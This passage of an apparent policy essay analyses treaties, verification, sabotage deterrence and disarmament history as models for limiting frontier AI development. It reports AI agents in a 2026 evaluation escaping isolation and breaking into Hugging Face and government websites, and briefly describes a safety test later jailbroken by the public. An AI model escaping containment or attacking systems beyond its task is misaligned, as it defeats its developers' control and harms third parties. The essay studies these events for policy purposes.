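It is harder to answer the argument that China gains because it is behind. If governments set the threshold at the size of today's largest American training runs, Chinese companies could catch up to it while American companies could go no further. The US government would have to decide that a safer race, or no race at all, was worth losing part of its lead. Some Americans would accept that, but Dodge and Hochberg clearly would not.

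They could also object that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. According to an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, *k* should count the time until a government responds to a violation, not just until it detects one. A breach that inspectors find within a year and officials debate for three more has the same effect as four years of hidden cheating. Daley recommends agreeing on penalties in advance, starting with extra inspections and the loss of market access. This would shorten the debate, though governments could still argue about whether a breach had occurred.

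### How a limit would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how they can leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training. The cap is meant to gain time for safety research and for society to prepare for dangers such as AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and mass unemployment. Governments would raise the cap in stages as the danger fell, because stopping permanently would mean giving up large economic benefits.

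Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly contained terms for a dissatisfied member to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause allowing withdrawal over "extraordinary events". North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many governments don't recognise its exit.

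Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how well they preserve sovereignty, how easily states can verify them and whether they have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone knows when it arrives | The danger may be no smaller by then |
| No serious AI accidents for some time | States can count accidents | A quiet period under the cap says little about what would happen without it |
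| Enough progress on safety | It addresses the danger directly | Experts and governments may disagree about how much is enough |

Companies that want the cap raised would also work hard to meet the literal requirements of any safety test. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened it to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

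Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started catching up.

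This is a sensible compromise for governments that are unsure how dangerous AI will be, but the cap would be harder to maintain near the end. Companies would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare larger runs in the fifth year. A government that expected to win the next stage of the race could reject both the new conditions and the extension. In Finke's scenario, a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation. Alternatively, members could hold digital keys to each other's AI systems, so that any of them could stop the others from training. They could then enforce the limit themselves, but each would give its rivals partial control of its AI.

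### Losing the ability to stop

All of these designs assume that governments can still find the chips and that a large training run is still the main thing to prevent. Without this ability, a government can't stop AI development even if it wants to. If a government has an 80 percent chance of wanting to stop AI development in 2032 but only a 25 percent chance of still being able to, its chance of stopping it can't be higher than 25 percent.

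Barnett identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups, and judges how reversible each would be.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Subversion of monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | |
| Erosion of the threshold | | Training spread across many sites; failed limits on research | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI |
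| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Three of the four reversible pathways are political. A new president can stand up to AI companies, accept inspectors or threaten penalties, but nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a more efficient way to train a model. A state that waits until it is frightened enough to act may therefore change its politics in time but still face technical advances it cannot undo.

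The pathways also make each other worse. If governments lose track of many chips, for example, gains in efficiency become more dangerous because people can do more with the untracked chips. States would then find it harder to convince each other that they were complying, and they might refuse to sign an agreement.

These are the judgments of one researcher, Barnett, who has argued for a global halt. His broad definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop another, so governments could disagree about whether a company had already built one. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He sees this as a reason to act early, but a sceptic could see it as a reason to avoid precautions that may prove unnecessary or too late.

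The precautions he proposes are much less demanding than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production in few places, pay for research on monitoring and make developers report dangerous abilities in their models. The US and Chinese governments could also start telling each other where their large data centres are. Dodge and Hochberg would reject that exchange, but they too want to know where the chips are and to stop chipmaking tools from spreading to more countries. A government could therefore take several of these steps before deciding whether it wants an agreement with its rival.

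## When shared danger or a rival's threat produces restraint

A government that knows how to verify compliance with a limit on AI still needs a reason to want one. Rivals have little goodwill toward each other, but fear might be reason enough. A government may hold back because it thinks the technology could ruin it along with its enemies, or because it expects a rival to sabotage its AI projects if it continues them.

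### Why winning might not be worth it

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of their case for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. The paper then argues that if these premises are true, the race is too dangerous to run.

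The argument starts with war. A rival that expects a superintelligence project to take away its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The state leading the race could escape this danger only if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence means, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals thought they might win. But unaware rivals would not be racing, so the leader would have no reason to race either. The project would be hard to hide because it needs huge data centres. And if the rivals think they might win, the race must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Rivals that can steal the leader's work by spying will keep up, and those that can't will have more reason to attack.

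The leading state might also lose control of the AI it builds. For one state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave its engineers very little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman claim that the premises behind the race make loss of control more likely and worse, but they take no position on how likely it is.

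Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower every other institution in their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat China. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose the race, but it is a weak source of restraint, because the officials who would hold that power may not object to having it, and China is not a democracy in the first place.

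Katzke and Futerman's argument persuades only people who accept its premises. A government that expects AI to improve gradually, with rivals close behind, has less reason to fear a preventive attack or a runaway system. It may still race for money or an ordinary military advantage, and the argument gives it little reason to stop.

### How danger changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma between States A and B, a state received 5 if it raced alone, 3 if both held back, 1 if both raced, and 0 if it held back while the other raced. Suppose that racing, whether by one state or both, also carries a 15 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20. Each state's expected payoff then falls by 3 unless both hold back.

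| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). If B races, A should still race (−2 against −3), because the danger is there anyway and A may as well compete for the prize. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 6*p* − 3 from restraint and 4*p* − 2 from racing, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is one half or more.

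How much trust A needs depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Value of racing alone | When A should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | Never; the prisoner's dilemma remains |
| 10% | 3 | Only if it is certain that B will |
| 15% | 2 | If it is at least 50% sure that B will |
| 25% | 0 | If it is at least 25% sure that B will |

Two governments with the same weapons, rivalry and inspectors could behave quite differently if one thinks the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 25 percent. Most of the dispute over shared danger concerns what leaders believe about AI.

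Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same idea with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing is worth 1. As printed, the table makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. This contradicts their text, so two of the payoffs seem to have been swapped. With those corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

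The 15 percent example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each project instead had its own independent 15 percent chance of causing the disaster, the combined chance would be about 28 percent. Mutual racing would then be worth about −4.6 to A, which is worse than the −3 it gets by holding back while B races, so A should hold back even if it is sure that B will race. A government that trusts its own engineers much more than its rival's will not reach this conclusion, because it will believe that its own project adds little danger.

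### When a frightened state still races

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can fear AI and still build it. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it stops, China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because building carries the lower risk.

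Inspections could reverse that decision by lowering the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent. Counting other dangers could also reverse it. If the race also had a 15 percent chance of causing a ruinous war before anyone finished, the total risk of going ahead would be 23.5 percent, so the United States should stop even without a treaty.

Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, since neither state would want to cheat unless it expected the other to. They even suggest that two governments might trust each other with little enforcement once each could see that the other was rational. This goes too far, because rational governments can disagree about the danger. Suppose government A puts the chance of disaster at 15 percent, while government B puts it at 5 percent and races whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, although it would have kept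 an agreement with a more worried rival. For such trust to work, both governments have to be afraid enough of disaster to hold back, and each has to know that the other is.

They are also more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, who put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. They agree with that view of AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work and would not yet be part of the wider economy. States could also train their largest models away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of the training would learn little about the military systems. But companies use their largest training runs to make products for ordinary customers, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether the next product will be the dangerous one.

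### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to leave it at the rival's mercy, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage such projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It doesn't require both governments to fear the technology itself. The sabotage would be a form of preventive action, driven by the same fear that makes declining states consider preventive war.

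*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to make sabotage between rival states more predictable. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, running from espionage through covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and, near the top, strikes on data centres. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they rarely had to use missiles, and they would build data centres far from cities. They would also keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each could still deter the other.

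Suppose that A races alone and B tries to sabotage its project. If B fails, A gets the usual 5. If B succeeds, A gets 1, because it has lost its chips and its investment. A would have got 3 by holding back, so the threat deters A if B has at least a 50 percent chance of success. If the prize is worth 50 instead of 5, B needs a 96 percent chance to deter A.

That second figure is why a bid for world dominance is hard to deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the institute where Barnett and Scher work, casts doubt on whether sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Developers who notice that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly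 sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but neither side stopped.

B could threaten more than the AI project. If a successful attack also destroyed power stations and ports worth 40 to A, B would need only a 53 percent chance of success to deter A from pursuing the prize of 50. But B would then be threatening a general war, which its sabotage was meant to avoid.

The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a state that obeys the threat gives up its programme, while a state that ignores it at worst loses its programme. In the example, A would then still get 3 after successful sabotage, so it should race unless B is certain to succeed. This overstates the case somewhat, since a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for something else.

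Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival might choose less risky methods, divert money from research to protecting itself, and reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, though they concede that a determined state may not give up.

### Knowing when to strike

Nuclear deterrence had the advantage that both sides knew what would start a war. Wildeford and Delaney compare the nuclear threat in detail with the threat to sabotage a rival's AI in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

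| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| Can the other side see the trigger? | Yes, in time to respond | Only partly, and perhaps too late |
| Does it work? | Almost certainly | Perhaps, but the rival can rebuild or train elsewhere |
| Do both sides understand the threat? | Yes | Not yet |

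Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the Cold War standard. They argue that a state planning to disrupt a project before it succeeds doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and that it doesn't matter whether the victim knows who did it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

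Detection is a harder problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was about to build superintelligence.

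Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a breakthrough. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 percent of such years and in 10 percent of ordinary ones. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is only about 32 percent. Under the earlier numbers for preventive war, a state should attack when the risk exceeds 20 percent. If it assumes that a breakthrough means domination, it will attack on the first alarm and be wrong about two times in three. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance to about 81 percent, but the state may not think it has time to wait for one.

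Each side also knows that the other is making these calculations. A government that expects an attack on its data centres might strike first to protect them, even if it has no plans for dominance. Spying to prevent this may increase the danger, since an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal the results too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They are partly right, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence, accepts that a race without deterrence is dangerous too. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want norms to shift so that governments can more easily justify disrupting a rival's project. That would make attacks easier to order, including when the intelligence behind them is wrong.

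### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested treating an intelligence recursion (fully automated AI research) as a red line. He and Khoja think it would last long enough for rivals to detect and sabotage it.

But companies automate research little by little. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, fear "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training it. A foreign government would know even less. By the time it was sure a rival had crossed the line, it might have only weeks to respond.

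Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threat can work without an exact line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison isn't very close, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas an AI company can automate a little more of its research every week and look much the same from outside. Their better answer is that governments could start with a vague line and use inspections to make it more precise.

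MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state that can't yet see what its rival is doing doesn't know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. States can see these sites, and stopping a rival there leaves a wide margin for error. But states would also have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, which makes the threat harder to justify. A government might bomb a laboratory to prevent its own subjugation, but it would be unlikely to do so to stop a rival from opening a chip factory.

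### Vulnerability or resilience

A rival may be able to deter a state that threatens sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. Washington could encourage that decision by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously worse than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

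Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is much more fragile than Mazarr suggests. Its data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

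Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and defend its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a rival must act or submit.

This plan, like the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, would make war less likely but do little to slow the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI projects stay vulnerable because this gives their owners a reason to hold back, whereas a state with well-protected data centres can ignore threats. Resilience is therefore the better policy if the main concern is a war over AI, but reducing the risk of losing control of the technology would require another source of restraint.

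Whether the threat of sabotage produces restraint also depends on what leaders believe about AI. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that the threat will slow states down only if the main governments already accept the logic of deterrence. A leader who regards a data centre as an ordinary business will see its destruction as aggression and may retaliate. MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI development, apart from imposing export controls. One possible answer, from Mazarr, is that American officials assumed the United States would stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw a long competition with no decisive moment.

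### Did the incidents of 2026 frighten governments?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests frontier AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government websites, and that other laboratories then disclosed similar episodes. These incidents showed that AI could act against its developers' wishes and that any country could be a victim.

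In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit that month, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

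Trump was unmoved. He rejected international control of AI at the United Nations in September. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to A News's *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people must carefully manage some bad elements. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. These statements are what we would expect from a leader who thought the 5 percent row of the table described his situation.

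Xi sounded more worried. In the summer he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, and in Shenzhen he asked Trump for closer coordination to prevent AI risks. But a Chinese leader might say this whether or not he was afraid, because limits on frontier AI would constrain the leading country most. A year earlier, Xi was already promoting a global AI body and the United States was already refusing to let international bodies regulate AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The two leaders' public positions on international control were much the same before and after the incidents.

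The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating. Earlier incidents may well have encouraged the agreement. But it doesn't require either country to train a smaller model or delay one, so it is evidence of shared concern but not of restraint.

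This is a weak test of the assurance argument, which does not predict that an unworried leader will hold back. The incidents were alarming but far from catastrophic. Suppose that a leader sees a 5 percent chance that racing will end in disaster, and that incidents like these are twice as likely if racing will end in disaster as they are if it won't. The incidents should then raise his estimate to about 9.5 percent, just short of the 10 percent above which holding back can be his better choice. If they are three times as likely, his estimate should rise to about 14 percent, but he should still hold back only if he is at least 58 percent confident that his rival will.

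A worse accident might frighten both governments enough, if they agreed it was an accident. If they had been secretly sabotaging each other's training runs, each might blame the other when a model went out of control, and the event would make them more afraid of each other than of AI. The new channel would let one government quickly tell the other that it had lost control of a system, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

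## Which weapons states have given up, and why

Since the late 1980s, Washington and Moscow have taken tens of thousands of nuclear warheads out of service. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Yet Henry Kissinger claimed that no great power has ever declined to develop a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote with Kissinger about AI arms control, repeats the claim in *The National Insecurity of AI*.

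Kissinger could be right despite these cases, since a state can develop a weapon and later give it up. The cases are also compatible with realism if the weapons had little value by the time states gave them up. What we can learn from the cases therefore depends on what each state lost, what it got in return, who could verify the disarmament, and what happened next.

### The American offer of 1946

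In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Since nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors would only have to find one, without working out what it was for.

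Under Baruch's plan, countries would first agree on the controls, put them into operation and set penalties for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its full know-how. Baruch said a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up "any winning weapons". He also wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council veto to protect a violator, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

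The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out supervision afterwards. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Suppose that each state would have gained 4 units from a working agreement. The Soviet Union would have lost 6 if it had opened its territory and the Americans had then kept their bombs, and the United States would have lost 10 if it had disarmed and the Soviets had then refused inspectors. The Soviet Union should then have opened its territory first, as the Americans proposed, only if it was at least 60 percent sure that the United States would disarm. For the United States to disarm first, as the Soviets proposed, it would have had to be at least 71 percent sure that the Soviet Union would admit inspectors.

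Smaller steps reduce the trust that each side needs. If the Soviet Union could have revealed a fifth of its secrets at a time, it would have risked only 1.2 on the first step and needed to be only 23 percent sure. But the American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, and a state can't easily open just a fifth of its territory to a survey. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have stopped the process partway through.

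The American negotiators were cautious because disarming in one step would have left the Soviets militarily superior. The United States had quickly sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies.

On 30 December, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued for years without result, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

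Soviet documents suggest that Stalin would not have accepted a fairer plan either. In August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. He did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, after a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet position seemed to oppose all verification, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* doubts that he wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said decades later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

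Realists can fairly cite this case as support for their view. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had several sufficient causes of failure, including mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world, so the outcome doesn't show which cause mattered most. They also point out that influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. One was Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, who, according to Allison, wanted to share the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain.

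How long the Americans expected their lead to last may also have mattered. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought the Soviets would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it would more likely take them 20. By Ikenberry's argument about temporary leads, the shorter estimate gave Washington more reason to make a deal.

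### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa decided in 1974 to develop a small nuclear deterrent. Its white-minority government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, and Cuban troops began arriving in Angola the next year. The government planned seven devices and finished six. If the situation became desperate, it would privately tell a power such as the United States that it had the bomb, in the hope of persuading that power to intervene. It did not intend to use the devices in battle.

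In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk explained why he ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after becoming president in 1989. Angola had a ceasefire, 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was over. He concluded that the deterrent was "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. He signed the order to dismantle the weapons on 26 February 1990, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991. In return, it got an end to American nuclear sanctions, access to foreign nuclear technology and, after a 12-year absence, its seat at the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

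Some people suspect that the government also wanted to keep the bomb from the African National Congress (ANC), with which it was starting negotiations. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* suggests that it may not have wanted an ANC government to inherit the weapon, though de Klerk denied this. If the suspicion is right, a ruling group destroyed a weapon partly to keep it from its domestic successors, a motive that theories about rival states don't cover.

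South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons without outside observers. De Klerk appointed a South African physics professor to audit the work, and disclosed the weapons only in March 1993, three years after ordering them dismantled. The country's first declaration to the IAEA had not mentioned them. In 1992 inspectors noticed apparent discrepancies in the uranium records but reported no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

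After the announcement, South Africa opened its sites and files. By September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the country had accounted for the highly enriched uranium from its pilot plant. The agency did not report the broader finding, that South Africa had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, until its statement for 2010. Inspectors needed almost two decades to reach full confidence, even though the programme was small and the government cooperated. No international body verified the end of South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

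South Africa's surrender of its six nuclear devices was less final than it sounds, because the government kept their highly enriched uranium. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates that each device contained 50 to 60 kilograms, or 300 to 360 kilograms in total. The government melted the metal down for civilian use, and the country still has highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. But South Africa has not tried to rebuild the bomb in more than thirty years under several presidents, which is better evidence of lasting restraint than the original decision.

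### The warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine and about 1,400 in Kazakhstan. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles, each with one warhead. All three countries agreed in May 1992 to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996.

It is disputed whether Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up a nuclear deterrent or only returned someone else's. Moscow held the launch codes, and according to The National Interest, the successor states had "very limited control" over the weapons on their soil. But Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads, Ukraine's factories had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles, and some analysts thought its engineers could have taken control of the weapons within a year or two. However, Ukraine had no plant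 for making or servicing warheads, and it was nearly bankrupt.

Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia would one day threaten it. He was right about the threat, but whether Ukraine should have tried to keep the weapons depends on its chances of getting a deterrent that worked. Suppose the chance of invasion was 40 percent if Ukraine disarmed, 5 percent if it had a working deterrent, and 50 percent if it tried to keep the weapons and failed, because the attempt would have isolated it. If the attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, the overall risk of invasion would have been 36.5 percent, only slightly lower than if Ukraine disarmed. If it had a 60 percent chance, the risk would have been 23 percent.

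Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling, and the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. They agreed to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult each other if questions arose about the commitments.

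Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Baruch had raised this problem in 1946. A promise that relies on the Council gives little protection from a state that can block the Council. Kazakhstan, which also gave up its nuclear weapons and received similar assurances, has not been invaded. Belarus has let Russian nuclear weapons back onto its territory, under Russian control.

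Ukraine's disarmament was easy to check, because Russia counted the warheads as they arrived and American inspectors could watch Ukraine destroy the missile silos, but nobody in 1994 could verify what a Russian government would want in 2014.

### Libya trades in an unfinished programme

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programmes, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Its nuclear programme consisted largely of centrifuge parts and bomb designs bought from a smuggling network, and Libya was probably years from having a weapon. American and British teams flew out the most sensitive equipment, and international inspectors checked the rest. Libya gained relief from most sanctions and, by 2006, full diplomatic relations with Washington.

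In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. The new authorities then found chemical weapons he had never declared. He had cheated on part of the bargain, but this was not why NATO intervened.

North Korea's government said publicly in 2011 that Libya had been tricked into disarming. Gaddafi might not have had a usable bomb by then even if he had continued his weapons program, but what happened to him can frighten other leaders either way. His overthrow and the invasion of Ukraine make even sincere later offers of security in exchange for weapons harder to believe.

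### Germs and gas

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. They were also cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so the United States would probably be safer if nobody had them.

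Suppose that biological weapons added 1 unit to American power, while their spread to other countries would reduce it by 3. Giving them up would then benefit the United States if it lowered the chance of that spread by more than about 33 percentage points. The United States wouldn't have to trust the Soviet Union, because American nuclear weapons would still have deterred a Soviet biological attack.

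The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union, a founding member, promised to give up biological weapons, but at about the same time it started the largest secret programme in history to develop them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors described the programme to Western intelligence. South Africa also ratified the convention in 1975 and had a biological weapons programme in the 1980s.

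The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and its record is better. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. Inspectors watched the destruction until the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. By then gas had lost much of its value to major armies, which have masks, protective suits and more reliable weapons.

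Even so, some states cheated. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Russia declared in September 2017 that it had finished destroying its stockpile. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed what it declared, but they have much more trouble finding any small quantities it kept back.

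### Fewer missiles on both sides

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under this Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Many of the Soviet missiles were modern and accurate. In return, the United States removed missiles from West Germany that might have reached Soviet territory within about ten minutes.

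The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. Russia faced few consequences for the violation in those five years. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

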